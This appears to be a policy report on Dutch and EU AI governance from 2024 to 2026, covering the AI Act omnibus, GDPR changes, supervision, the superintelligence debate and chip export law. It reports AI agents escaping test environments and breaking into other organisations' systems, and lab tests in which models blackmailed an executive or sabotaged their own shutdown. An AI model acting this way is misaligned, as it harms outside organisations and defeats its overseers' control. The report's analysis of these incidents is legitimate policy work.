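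The Dutch cabinet wanted Europe to build more general-purpose AI models itself. In a BNC fiche of 1 March (Tweede Kamer, *Fiche*, 2024), it wrote that having advanced models early was a strategic advantage and that depending on foreign models was risky, for instance if they did not fit European values. It made a European open-source foundation model one of its priorities within a €75 million budget for digital projects, and it supported developing European AI chips. By May it was also exploring a national facility with computing power for large models.

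The fiche responded to a Commission package that included the creation of the European AI Office, which opened within the Commission on 21 February 2024. The cabinet postponed its opinion on the Office's tasks, then sent it to the Tweede Kamer on 8 May. The Office has exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models. It also helps write guidelines and codes of practice, develops tests, advises on AI innovation and coordinates international cooperation.

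The cabinet approved of all these tasks and said it had worked hard with other countries to get European supervision of general-purpose models. It argued that these models could affect the whole EU and that member states would do better to pool the specialist knowledge and money needed to supervise them. It added that national authorities would keep their powers over AI systems and that the Office would cost the Dutch treasury nothing extra, because the existing EU budget covered it.

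Export licensing relies partly on national intelligence services, but experts on large AI models are scarce everywhere, and a company can release a model in all 27 member states on the same day. The Netherlands also had no company like Mistral to protect, although ministers did not give this as a reason. Unless EU law allows stricter national rules, a Dutch regulator that considers a general-purpose model too dangerous has to ask the Commission to act.

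## Dutch positions in EU AI debates since the Act was adopted

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but most of its duties start later. Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the rules for those models since 2 August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. By the autumn of 2025 the European Commission was preparing to postpone them, and the Dutch government had to decide how much of the law to defend.

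### Clearer rules or later ones

The case for postponement was practical. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make them accurate and to let people oversee them, but it doesn't specify how accurate they must be or which controls are enough. Technical standards are supposed to supply those details, but the organisations writing them had fallen behind, so a company that guessed might have had to do the work twice. On the other hand, a delay would not itself make the rules clearer, job applicants and borrowers would have to wait longer for protection, and companies that had prepared on time would have spent the money early for nothing.

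The Netherlands leaned against delaying the AI rules. In October, Henning (2025) reported in *Dutch want to clarify AI rules instead of delaying them* on a Dutch position paper that also proposed ways to simplify digital reporting and privacy rules. The next month, the cabinet shared a non-paper on digital regulation with parliament, probably the same text. The cabinet wanted the EU to keep the aims of its digital laws intact, cut compliance costs with practical tools, and ensure that supervisors in different countries interpret the laws the same way. It repeated these principles in a BNC fiche that the Tweede Kamer published in December. The cabinet was also trying to scrap 500 rules at home, so it did not want to keep every administrative requirement.

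On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two packages of amendments, known as omnibuses, one of which would amend the AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules would start to apply six or twelve months after the Commission decided that companies had enough support to comply. If it never made that decision, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices. Those dates were 16 and 12 months later than the original ones.

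The Dutch cabinet opposed tying the start date to a Commission decision, which would have left companies unsure when it would fall. It also wanted a shorter delay for standalone systems. In a letter of 6 March, *Naderend Raadscompromis Omnibus AI* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2026), state secretary Aerdts told parliament that enough governments seemed ready to drop the link but too few would accept a shorter delay. The final law set fixed deadlines, as the cabinet wanted, but chose December 2027 and August 2028, the latest dates in the Commission's proposal.

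The Dutch did better on several smaller points. A developer working in a sensitive field, such as recruitment, can conclude that its own system poses no significant risk and so avoid the high-risk rules, but the Act requires it to record that conclusion in a public database. The Commission wanted to drop this requirement, although regulators would then have trouble finding these systems. The cabinet wanted to keep it, and in March Aerdts expected the Council to agree. The Council also seemed willing to keep employers responsible for training staff who work with AI, and to let developers use data on people's race or health to correct bias only where strictly necessary.

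State secretary Aerdts was pleased with the expected text overall, but the Dutch Senate had placed a scrutiny reservation on both omnibuses, which obliged the cabinet to withhold its approval in Brussels. Aerdts asked senators to lift the reservation for the AI omnibus, warning that keeping it on a text the cabinet liked might weaken the cabinet's negotiating position on the other omnibus.

The last dispute was over how the Act applies to products. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in some products, including machinery. For others, such as cars, the EU first has to write the requirements into the law for that sector. Some governments and the European Parliament wanted to move more products into this second group, which would spare manufacturers from proving the same machine safe under two laws. The Netherlands signed a Spanish non-paper against this. According to the Ministerie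 van Economische Zaken's *Digitaal pakket van de Europese Commissie* (2026), the cabinet feared long delays and thought that nobody might ever check some AI-specific requirements, such as data quality or a person's ability to intervene.

Talks broke down over this on 28 April 2026. Eight days later, the Dutch did not object to a compromise that moved only machinery, with safeguards meant to carry the AI requirements into the machinery rules. Aerdts explained that other governments had shifted quickly, the August deadline was close, and the package contained an urgent new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or depict child abuse. Dutch negotiators had questioned how regulators would enforce the ban but did not oppose it.

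The European Parliament adopted the omnibus in June, and it took effect in July. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls its changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU only gained time. Raposo also believes the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding. That was not the Dutch complaint, but Raposo's criticism of the omnibus supports the original Dutch argument that postponement is a poor substitute for clarity.

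The omnibus changed neither the duties for developers of general-purpose models nor the threshold of 10^25 training operations. None of the changes the cabinet described in its fiche affected those duties, and the additions made in 2026 concerned AI systems and products. For the employer in the 2023 debate who turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool, high-risk duties start only in December 2027, although the developer of the underlying model has had legal duties since August 2025.

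### Personal data for training AI

The wider Digital Omnibus would change the EU's rules on privacy, data and cybersecurity. The cabinet was much more critical of this package, mainly because of its changes to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use personal data. It can ask for consent, which is impractical for an AI developer that collects billions of web pages. It can also rely on a "legitimate interest" if it can show that it needs the data and that its interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. The Commission proposed a clause confirming legitimate interest as a ground for developing and operating AI. A second clause would cover sensitive data that end up in a training set despite efforts to keep them out, such as a forum post about someone's illness.

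Developers already often rely on legitimate interest for training, but lawyers dispute whether the law allows it (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). An explicit rule would reduce that uncertainty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting both clauses. Critics called the first clause a blanket permission (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

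The Dutch cabinet sided with the critics because it read the proposal as declaring in advance that an AI developer had a legitimate interest, without the usual test of need and balance. By June 2026 it wanted the clause deleted and not moved to an introductory recital, since even a recital might suggest that AI developers pass the test automatically. Aerdts and Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, set out this position in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Naderende Raadspositie Omnibus Digitaal* (2026).

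On sensitive data, the cabinet again preferred deletion. The Commission would let a developer keep such data if removing them took disproportionate effort, while the Dutch fallback text would allow this only if removal was technically impossible. The difference could be large in practice, because a developer can nearly always remove a particular post by retraining the model without it, though at great expense.

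For a while the Council seemed to be moving toward the Dutch position. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft of 15 April rejected the legitimate-interest clause. Then more governments began to press for bigger changes to the GDPR. Cyprus had planned a vote for late June, but it was delayed until the Irish presidency. On 21 October the member states agreed on a negotiating mandate that restored a version of the clause.

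The table compares the cabinet's aims in June with that mandate. It draws on Cornelißen's account, Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

| Subject | Commission proposal | Dutch aim | Council mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrow it | Keep it | Kept, with new rules on pseudonymised data |
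| Legitimate interest for AI | A special clause | No clause, not even a recital | A special clause |
| Sensitive data in AI training | Allow leftovers if removal takes disproportionate effort | Delete, or allow only if removal is technically impossible | Allowed, with new safeguards |
| Reporting of cyber incidents | One European entry point | National entry points | National entry points |

The Dutch loss on legitimate interest may be smaller than it looks, because the Council's clause refers back to the GDPR's existing article on the subject and keeps people's right to object. A developer would therefore probably still have to weigh its interest against theirs, which was the main Dutch concern. But the cabinet had also worried about the signal that a special clause for AI would send, and it failed to keep such a clause out.

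The cabinet had also repeatedly asked for an impact assessment, since the Commission had published the omnibus without one. Too few governments supported the request, although the Commission admitted in April that it had skipped such assessments too often. Germany, which also wanted an assessment, voted against the mandate with Austria and Estonia. The Netherlands did not join them, possibly because it had secured the definition of personal data, which the cabinet considered one of the most consequential points for privacy, and had campaigned with five other governments for national incident reporting.

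On 2 November the cabinet sent the Dutch parliament its comparison of the mandate with Dutch aims, Rijksoverheid's *Raadscompromis Omnibus Digitaal oktober 2026* (2026). The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its position in February 2027. The European Parliament's political groups held very different positions in October, so the AI clause could change again.

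### Which supervisor for which AI

In 2023 the Dutch cabinet asked for strong European supervision of general-purpose models, with codes detailing the legal duties. The EU has now built most of that system.

Independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all such models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with systemic risk. A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to decide beforehand which risks it will accept, test its model against those limits, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. It must always consider four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused.

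Meta still has to meet the duties in the Act and show in some other way that it does. Each company that signed the code proposes its own limits on risk, and the AI Office has to judge whether they are good enough.

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Its first big test concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, which both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reported, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December 2026. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

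Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has the power to intervene. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. The Commission could reply that a developer has to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. That argument is stronger for a model already on sale in Europe. If the lawyers are right, the European supervision that the Dutch worked for would start only after some of the most dangerous work was over. Dutch ministers can give the Commission their opinion, but they have no vote on whether it opens an investigation.

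The cabinet has been more cautious about extending the AI Office's powers from models to the systems built with them. In the AI omnibus, the Commission proposed making the Office the only supervisor of high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model when the same organisation developed both. That makes sense for a company like Google, because a single regulator can examine its model and product together. But if the Dutch police trained a language model and built an investigation tool on it, the AI Office might supervise police officers using the tool, although policing is largely a national responsibility. Aerdts wrote in March that such cases would become more common as more organisations trained their own models, and that the Council seemed willing to prevent the conflict.

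National supervisors oversee most other AI systems. The Act's duties apply directly, but Dutch law must name the authorities that enforce them and set the penalties they can impose. The Netherlands missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities. Aerdts later announced a public consultation on a draft implementing law, as MLex's *Dutch government opens six-week consultation on AI law* reported.

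Choosing supervisors mainly means choosing between expertise in AI and expertise in the field where it is used. In November 2024, the Dutch data protection authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure advised the government to combine the two. Existing inspectorates would check AI in products they already knew, so the health inspectorate would handle medical devices. The data protection authority would supervise most other high-risk uses, with exceptions such as finance, and the two authorities would coordinate supervision overall. A hospital would then deal with a familiar inspector, but a company selling the same software to hospitals, banks and schools might have to deal with three supervisors. The cabinet has said it wants a clear division of roles and enough staff, to avoid decisions that look arbitrary.

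### European AI and European suppliers

The Commission also wants Europe to use and build more AI. Its Apply AI strategy of October 2025 set aside about €1 billion until 2027 to promote AI in sectors from health care to defence. It included a "Frontier AI" initiative to bring together leading European organisations to develop advanced models.

In a fiche that the Tweede Kamer received on 14 November 2025, the cabinet supported most of the strategy but doubted that it was big enough. It also thought the Commission should be more selective, because Europe could not lead in every kind of advanced AI and should concentrate on niches where it was already strong or that mattered most for its independence. The cabinet asked whether the Frontier AI initiative could reach its goals, given its broad scope and the cost of developing frontier models. That doubt is reasonable, since the budget for the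 entire strategy would pay for only about a fiftieth of the one-gigawatt data centre in Patel's estimate.

The cabinet's doubts were about money and focus. It did not ask whether a European race to build frontier models might add to the dangers the AI Act is meant to control. It also offered no extra money. The funds had to come from the existing EU budget, and as a caretaker government, the cabinet left new national AI policy to its successor.

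By June 2026 that successor faced a sharper debate. The American order that cut off two Anthropic models had just shown how quickly Europe could lose access to foreign AI. The Commission had proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would, among other things, let governments favour European suppliers when buying cloud and AI services. Government contracts could give young European companies a dependable customer and make it harder for another government to switch off services that hospitals or ministries rely on. But buyers might pay more for a worse product, and trading partners might shut out European companies in return, which would matter to the Netherlands because its economy depends on exports.

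The Netherlands cautiously supports a European preference. State secretary Aerdts, answering questions from Dassen, a member for the pro-European party Volt, wrote that the EU should use such a preference sparingly and weigh its costs and benefits for each sector. Its purpose should be to make the Union more resilient or, if milder measures fail, to help create strategic new markets, and it should not hinder like-minded trading partners. It could apply to cloud services and AI. The Dutch government already had a policy of preferring European alternatives for its own use of generative AI, and Aerdts welcomed the decision of other European governments to switch to suppliers such as France's Mistral.

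At the same time, the cabinet was talking to leading foreign technology companies about setting up in the Netherlands. Dassen had asked whether it would approach Anthropic, and Aerdts replied that such talks were ongoing. The cabinet can pursue both policies, but an American company with an office in Amsterdam would still have to obey an American export order. Aerdts saw no need for the emergency European summit on AI that Dassen also proposed.

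### Firm duties, lighter paperwork

Since 2023 the Netherlands has wanted both binding rules and lighter burdens. It has usually defended duties that change what a developer or employer has to do, such as checking a system's data or weighing people's privacy, but it is willing to cut the forms, duplicate reports and unclear definitions that surround those duties. This preference seems fairly steady, since caretaker ministers took this line in 2025 and Jetten's cabinet continued it despite making reducing regulation a priority.

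It is less certain how hard the Netherlands would fight for it. Aerdts told senators in May that the EU had adopted many Dutch positions, but the EU's privacy supervisors or larger governments also supported several of them, so their adoption is weak evidence of Dutch influence. The Dutch were in the minority on the length of the delay and on machinery, and they accepted the compromise. Nobody has tested their resolve on general-purpose models since 2023, because the omnibus did not change the rules for those models. The cabinet's public positions on the two omnibuses did not include stricter duties for the most powerful models or a ceiling on their size.

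## The dispute in The Hague over extreme AI risk

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI developer Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Two days later, Stoffer, a member of the Dutch House of Representatives for the small conservative Protestant party SGP, sent the cabinet written questions about the warnings.

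State secretary Aerdts replied on 26 October, also on behalf of the justice minister, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s* (Aerdts, 2026). *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (Cedar News, 2026), published the same day, reports that the cabinet recognises the concerns and does not rule out that rapid progress will eventually bring risks that disrupt society. But the cabinet sees no merit in banning superintelligent AI, AI that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task.

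The cabinet and its critics agree that AI might do enormous damage, but disagree about whether governments should decide in advance where development has to stop. Others in The Hague worry more that the Netherlands will fall behind and depend on foreign companies, and some politicians share that fear and also want hard limits.

### Why the cabinet draws no line

Prime minister Mark Rutte had already opposed a "pause button" for AI development in June 2023, the week the European Parliament voted on its version of the AI Act. The pause would have given governments time to think about their next steps. Rutte argued that nobody can stop progress or should want to, and that governments should guide it, according to Hart van Nederland's *Rutte ziet niks in pauzeren ontwikkeling AI* (2023).

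Three years later, a parliamentary committee on public spending asked at what point the government would stop further AI development, and what it would do if AI became smarter than people. State Secretary Aerdts answered on 16 June 2026 in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* that the AI Act is the main framework for regulating AI and sets no point at which development becomes illegal (Aerdts, 2026).

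Aerdts expects AI to gradually overtake many people at more and more tasks. The cabinet wants to watch developments closely and respond to their effects rather than prepare for one scenario, because nobody can foresee exactly how AI will change the economy and society. It is also investing in AI research and infrastructure to make the Netherlands a leader in responsible AI.

The cabinet also relies on the EU to tighten the rules if necessary. Aerdts pointed out that the EU can adjust the AI Act's risk categories as the technology changes. That could take a while. The Commission can change the computing threshold for general-purpose models alone, but a new prohibition needs the agreement of the Council and the European Parliament. The latest prohibition, on AI-made sexual images, was part of the AI omnibus, which took about eight months to become law even though lawmakers were in a hurry.

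Another argument starts from the Dutch government's view that AI creates shared risks no country can address alone. A purely Dutch ban on superintelligence would achieve little, since the companies most likely to build it are American or Chinese. But this does not explain why the cabinet would not seek a ban together with other countries. The cabinet's international AI strategy suggests that this is partly because AI develops faster than states can reach agreements, and because the major players want very different things.

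Whether the government can safely wait and adjust depends on the kind of harm. If AI takes over bookkeeping, the government will see it in employment figures and can pay for retraining. The cabinet has set aside €100 million a year for adult learning from 2028. If a system escapes its developers' control, the first clear sign might be a disaster, and a new rule would come too late.

Setting a limit early also has drawbacks. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 38 times as many training operations as the proposed treaty against premature superintelligence would allow, and has caused no catastrophe. A government that had adopted the treaty's limit in 2023 would have blocked that model and its benefits. Stoffer's side can reply that a few years of slower progress is a small loss if the alternative might be extinction. People who disagree about the size of that risk will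 probably not settle the matter by debating how much progress would be lost.

### A threat without an enemy

The government had already assessed this risk in a joint analysis of AI threats, published on 9 December 2024 by the civilian intelligence service (AIVD), its military counterpart (MIVD) and the national counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV). They concluded that autonomous AI able to gain control over people was "for the time being" no threat to national security, and that the chance of it affecting national security was very small. They expected the danger in the following years to come mainly from people who deliberately used AI to do harm.

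On 25 September, Nicolaï, a senator for the Party for the Animals, quoted these conclusions in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)* (2026) and asked whether the services had revised them, referring to the break-ins by OpenAI's models during internal tests. One of the break-ins was at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given the models a legitimate testing task and had not intended the break-ins.

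These incidents mainly weaken the 2024 analysis's expectation that malicious users would account for most of the danger, because they show that AI agents can do unauthorised damage without a criminal or a hostile state behind them. Taking control over people would be a much bigger step, and the incidents do not show that AI can do it. The services could reasonably keep calling that unlikely, but they would need new arguments for "very small".

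The cabinet was still relying on the 2024 analysis in the summer of 2026. In May 2024 Six Dijkstra, then a member of the House, had tabled a motion with others on AI and security. In *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, 2026), dated 3 July, the three ministers say that the analysis fulfils the motion's first request and that their international AI strategy carries out the motion, and they announce no new assessment.

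Nicolaï also asked whether a draft law on the intelligence services could handle a threat that has no enemy behind it. Under the draft, the AIVD would investigate organisations and people whose goals or activities raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the state. The senator asked whom the service would investigate if an AI agent under test in California unexpectedly started attacking the Dutch power grid: the company, its directors, its engineers or the software itself.

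The AIVD's task is probably broad enough to allow an investigation, because a company's activities can be dangerous even when its goals are harmless. The MIVD's task is harder to apply. One of its duties concerns activities that aim to damage the armed forces' security or readiness, and an AI agent that strays into a military network may not be acting for anyone with that aim. The draft also has an emergency clause for sudden threats, and Nicolaï asked whether the services could use it in such a case or whether the investigation would still have to fall under one of their ordinary tasks.

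Export officials view danger similarly when they ask who will use a chip machine and for what. If a trade minister wanted to restrict machines because of the danger from autonomous AI, ASML's lawyers could quote the government's own security services, which called that danger very small. A revised assessment would therefore matter for chip policy as well as intelligence work.

### Dassen's limits and the fear of falling behind

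Dassen, the leader of Volt, wants both a ban on the most dangerous AI and a stronger European AI industry. His June 2026 policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, contains 17 proposals. In one, he asks the cabinet to work towards a worldwide coalition to ban AI that poses too great a risk to human dignity, and towards a non-proliferation treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons.

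Dassen thinks national rules are not enough because developers will move to the country with the weakest ones. He would first form a coalition of medium-sized countries, which are not competing to dominate the AI market, and bring in the United States and China later. Members would not allow anyone to make or sell the prohibited technology in their markets. The cabinet makes a similar point, that no country can handle AI alone, but draws the opposite conclusion about what to ask of other governments.

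An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could protect the lead of the United States and China, which Dassen does not want. The nuclear treaty recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other members to do without the weapons. Dassen would need a treaty that also required the leading countries to give something up, and those countries have the most to lose from it.

Dassen cites laboratory tests as evidence that AI may resist control. In one, Anthropic let its model Claude manage an executive's email. Claude read that the executive was having an affair and planned to replace it, and it tried to blackmail him. In other tests, eight of 13 models tried to sabotage their own shutdown. Researchers set up such situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use. The break-ins that Nicolaï cited are stronger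 evidence because they affected real systems.

The rest of the paper is about catching up in AI. Dassen wants the Netherlands to help pay for a European AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre, and to stop requiring public investment funds to earn back what they put into AI. He also wants the government to buy only European AI for critical services. He reconciles this with the limits he proposes by arguing that most of the benefits come from specialised AI and most of the risks from general-purpose AI. But companies build many specialised tools on general-purpose models, so a ban on some of those models could also take away tools he wants to keep.

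The cabinet answered the paper on 25 September in *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026). It agreed that AI's impact will keep growing, and that the country should use the opportunities while keeping control of the effects. The two sides differ more on American pressure. Dassen thinks European governments hesitate to penalise American technology companies because they fear economic or military retaliation. In June Aerdts told the spending committee that dependence on American AI does not prevent the Netherlands or the EU from regulating it, citing the AI Act as proof. The Act does show that Europe can pass such rules, but the Commission's expected investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI will be a better test of whether it can enforce them.

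Parliament has mostly pushed the cabinet to promote AI. Dassen counted 69 motions on the subject up to 15 May 2026. Forty promoted AI, seven of those by asking for lighter rules. The other 29 expressed concern, but only eight asked the government to regulate. Members tabled 916 motions on asylum in the same period. The count covers the motions members proposed, not how they voted. It also ends before the summer's incidents and September's warnings, so it may understate the concern in parliament now.

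Even a successful motion may change little. In 2023 the House adopted a Volt motion asking every ministry to analyse how AI would affect its work, although Rutte had called the idea too bureaucratic. Dassen says the state secretary responsible then replied with a single, general letter.

The fear of falling behind is also the main theme of the AI Deltaplan, a national plan from the Delta Instituut (November 2025), and of *Europe2031*, a report that imagines what might happen if Europe's AI strategy lacks ambition. In *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), the cabinet says both argue that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to stay in control of their own future. The plan's backers also see a role for safety research. The Delta Instituut is working out proposals for a Dutch AI research centre and for an institute that would inform politicians about AI's social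 effects and safety. But Aerdts told the committee in June that the national budget contained no money to carry out the plan.

The cabinet published its own vision, *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (Kabinet, 2026), on 6 November, the same day as that reply. In a similarly urgent opening, the cabinet argues that AI could radically change the economy, the labour market and national security, and that today's choices will determine how much influence the Netherlands keeps over the technology. This view gives the cabinet an obvious reason to dislike a ban, since the Netherlands cannot easily become a leader in something it is trying to stop.

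### What the international strategy asks of others

*De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* explains what the cabinet wants from other countries. Its three goals are a more competitive AI sector, less dependence on foreign suppliers, and the responsible and safe use of AI. It lists risks including cyberattacks, disinformation, military uses, and systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably. The strategy uses "systemic risk" more loosely than the AI Act does, for problems such as data centres' energy use and the erosion of human autonomy. It does not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

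The strategy pays more attention to access to advanced AI. It describes complete independence as neither achievable nor desirable, so the cabinet wants to secure access to the most advanced models where Europe cannot make its own. It would be hard to do that while campaigning to ban the next generation of those models.

Most of the strategy's tasks involve the EU, but computing power is one of the exceptions:

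| Task | Where the Netherlands wants to act |
|---|---|
| Reduce risky dependence and secure access to advanced AI | Within the EU |
| Give Europe a more assertive foreign policy on AI | Within the EU, including during the Dutch presidency in 2029 |
| Set technical standards for safe AI | Within the EU and with like-minded countries and companies |
| Control exports of dual-use AI applications | With national and European instruments |
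| Explore international oversight of powerful AI infrastructure | With like-minded countries |
| Consider a Dutch AI safety institute | At home |

The cabinet expects the EU to strengthen its influence abroad by using its market of 450 million consumers as leverage. Companies everywhere must follow European rules to sell there, and some countries already use the AI Act as a reference for their own laws. The cabinet also wants to make AI a regular part of the EU's common foreign and defence policy, where a single member state can normally hold up a common position.

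A 2025 report by the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which independently advises the government on foreign policy, influenced the concern about concentrated power in the strategy. The cabinet asks who has democratic control over the most important models if a few companies control them. The council had recommended acting against Big Tech's growing power while helping European companies to grow, and the cabinet endorsed this in its reply. Here too, ministers were more comfortable building an alternative than stopping the leading companies.

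Like Dassen, the cabinet wants to work with "middle powers", countries with some influence that are not leading the AI race. It also wants to stay close to the leaders where possible. Dassen thinks middle powers could begin agreeing on what nobody may build. The cabinet has broader aims, including joint work on chips, cloud services and defence. The same partners could serve both plans, but they would probably find it easier to share research costs than to agree on a ban.

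A Dutch safety institute might do more to bring the cabinet and its critics together. The cabinet is examining whether one is desirable and feasible, given the institutes that already advise it, and wants ties with an international network that measures and evaluates advanced AI. Members of parliament had pointed out that Britain's institute can test models through agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the Netherlands has no such institute. To respond to AI's dangers as they appear, the cabinet needs someone who can spot them early. An institute with access to unreleased models could also tell Stoffer and Nicolaï whether their fears were becoming more realistic.

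Jetten may have gone somewhat further in New York. In September, Dagelijkse Standaard's *Doodeng* (2026) reported that the prime minister had signed an international call on AI at the United Nations, and described the call as a demand for state control. Dagelijkse Standaard is a right-wing opinion site that opposes Jetten's party, and the article calls the plan a weapon of censorship, so its description is weak evidence of what the call asks for. Signing a call for stronger public control would still be compatible with the cabinet's rejection of a ban a month later.

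### From AI risk to chips

Dassen's paper links the danger of AI directly to the Dutch chip industry. Dassen argues that states will limit their own AI only if they can check that others are doing the same, and that the Netherlands, as home to ASML, is well placed to help. He wants the government to start a research programme with ASML on verification.

The methods he describes include a register that would record where advanced AI chips are and who controls them, and export rules that could attach conditions to the chips or block access to them. Sensors in data centres, or security features in the chips, might reveal that someone was using a large cluster for an undeclared project. Inspectors could then compare a country's declarations with how its chips were being used, much as they inspect nuclear sites.

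ASML is an odd place to start, because it doesn't make chips or data centres. Nvidia and other designers decide which security features a chip has, and TSMC manufactures it. The Dutch government might gain influence over these companies by using export licences to make the sale of EUV machines depend on their cooperation, but that would be far more aggressive than a research programme. None of Dassen's 17 proposals would limit how many machines ASML may sell.

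The cabinet comes closest to the subject in one sentence of the *Internationale AI-Strategie*, which says it is exploring further international governance of powerful AI infrastructure with like-minded countries to reduce the risks of misuse and escalation. Its example is "compute governance", a broad term for using computing power to oversee AI. This could mean registering large data centres, requiring companies to report big training runs, or capping the supply of chips. The cabinet does not say which it means, but "responsible use and oversight" sounds more like monitoring than a cap.

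The strategy's sentence on export control is about dual-use AI applications and does not mention lithography machines. The cabinet sees the Dutch semiconductor industry as a source of economic and diplomatic advantage, and it wants Europe to design more AI chips and expand its capacity to make them. The strategy therefore does not link AI risk to limits on chips or lithography machines, and part of it would increase the supply of chips.

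Compute governance could still lead to such a limit if the partners first learned to track large clusters and then agreed on a maximum size for them. The cabinet has committed only to exploring the idea. It plans to report to parliament on the strategy every two years, so the first report would be due in the summer of 2028.

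## Whether public security can justify a limit aimed at AI risk

If a future Dutch cabinet came to share Stoffer's fears and decided to ration lithography machines, it would need a legal reason that European judges accept, and the obvious one is public security. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that term for exports in three cases that began in the 1980s and early 1990s. All three involved goods bound for governments that Western countries distrusted, so it is unclear how far the rulings would support a limit based on fear of an accident with civilian AI.

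### Three exports and three rulings

The earliest case involved a machine for making chips. Aimé Richardt, who ran a French company, had agreed to supply a Soviet purchasing agency with equipment for producing bubble memory, a kind of memory chip. In May 1985 Aeroflot cancelled the flight from Paris, and Air France sent the goods by lorry to Luxembourg airport. Customs officers there seized an American-made machine because it lacked the special licence that Luxembourg required for strategic goods in transit to the Soviet Union.

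In *Criminal proceedings against Aimé Richardt and Les Accessoires Scientifiques SNC* (1991), the European Court of Justice accepted that public security includes a country's external security. Luxembourg could therefore require its own transit licence even though Richardt had completed the export formalities for the machine in France. But a government may restrict transit only if no milder measure would achieve the same aim. Confiscation might go too far, for example, if Luxembourg could send the machine back to France instead.

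The German company Fritz Werner wanted to sell a vacuum furnace to Libya. In 1991 Germany began requiring a licence to export such furnaces to Libya, because it feared that Libya would use them to develop missiles, and it refused Werner a licence. A Frankfurt court suspected that the government was protecting Germany's reputation more than its security.

In *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), the European Court of Justice treated Germany's export licence rule as EU trade policy despite its security purpose, but found that the general export regulation of the time could authorise it. The court read "public security" broadly, reasoning that a serious disturbance to a country's foreign relations or to the peaceful coexistence of nations can affect that country's security, because a country's security is hard to separate from that of the international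 community.

On the same day the judges decided *Leifer* (in Latvian, the European Court of Justice's *Krimināllieta pret Pēteru Leiferu [Peter Leifer] un citiem* (1995)). German prosecutors had charged three men with delivering equipment and chemicals to Iraq without licences between 1984 and 1988. The judges gave national authorities considerable discretion when security is under threat. Officials may make an exporter prove that the goods are for civilian use. They may also refuse a licence just because the goods are suitable for military use, depending on circumstances such as the political situation in the destination country. But the national court has to check that the restriction is proportionate, meaning that it is necessary and suitable and that a less restrictive one would not do.

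### Free exports and the exceptions

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2015/479* (2015) has since replaced the export regulation that the judges applied in 1995. It keeps the general rule that companies may export to countries outside the EU without quotas or similar limits. Article 10 lets a member state make exceptions on several grounds, including public security and the protection of human life and health.

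Protecting human life describes what people who fear uncontrolled AI want more naturally than public security does. EU judges have also ruled on uncertain health risks. In 2002 they upheld an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not yet proved that it made human infections harder to treat. They added that the authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

The Netherlands probably could not use Article 10 to cap exports of EUV machines. The article applies "without prejudice to other Union provisions", and the Dual-Use Regulation, a more specific law, gives member states no power to cap machines already on the common list. Dutch lawyers could argue that the Regulation was written with weapons, terrorism and human rights in mind, and leaves accidents with civilian AI to the general rules. The Commission would probably have the better argument, because the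 Dutch reading would let any member state ration a listed item by citing a reason that the Regulation does not mention.

The Commission can also restrict exports itself under the 2015 regulation, either to address shortages of essential products or to carry out international commitments made by the EU or by all its member states. If governments agreed on a worldwide cap on EUV machines, the Commission might be able to apply it in Europe without a new law. The regulation is aimed mainly at trade in raw materials and other primary products, so ASML could dispute its use for EUV machines. The Commission would also have to take account of existing ASML contracts that the Dutch government had reported to it.

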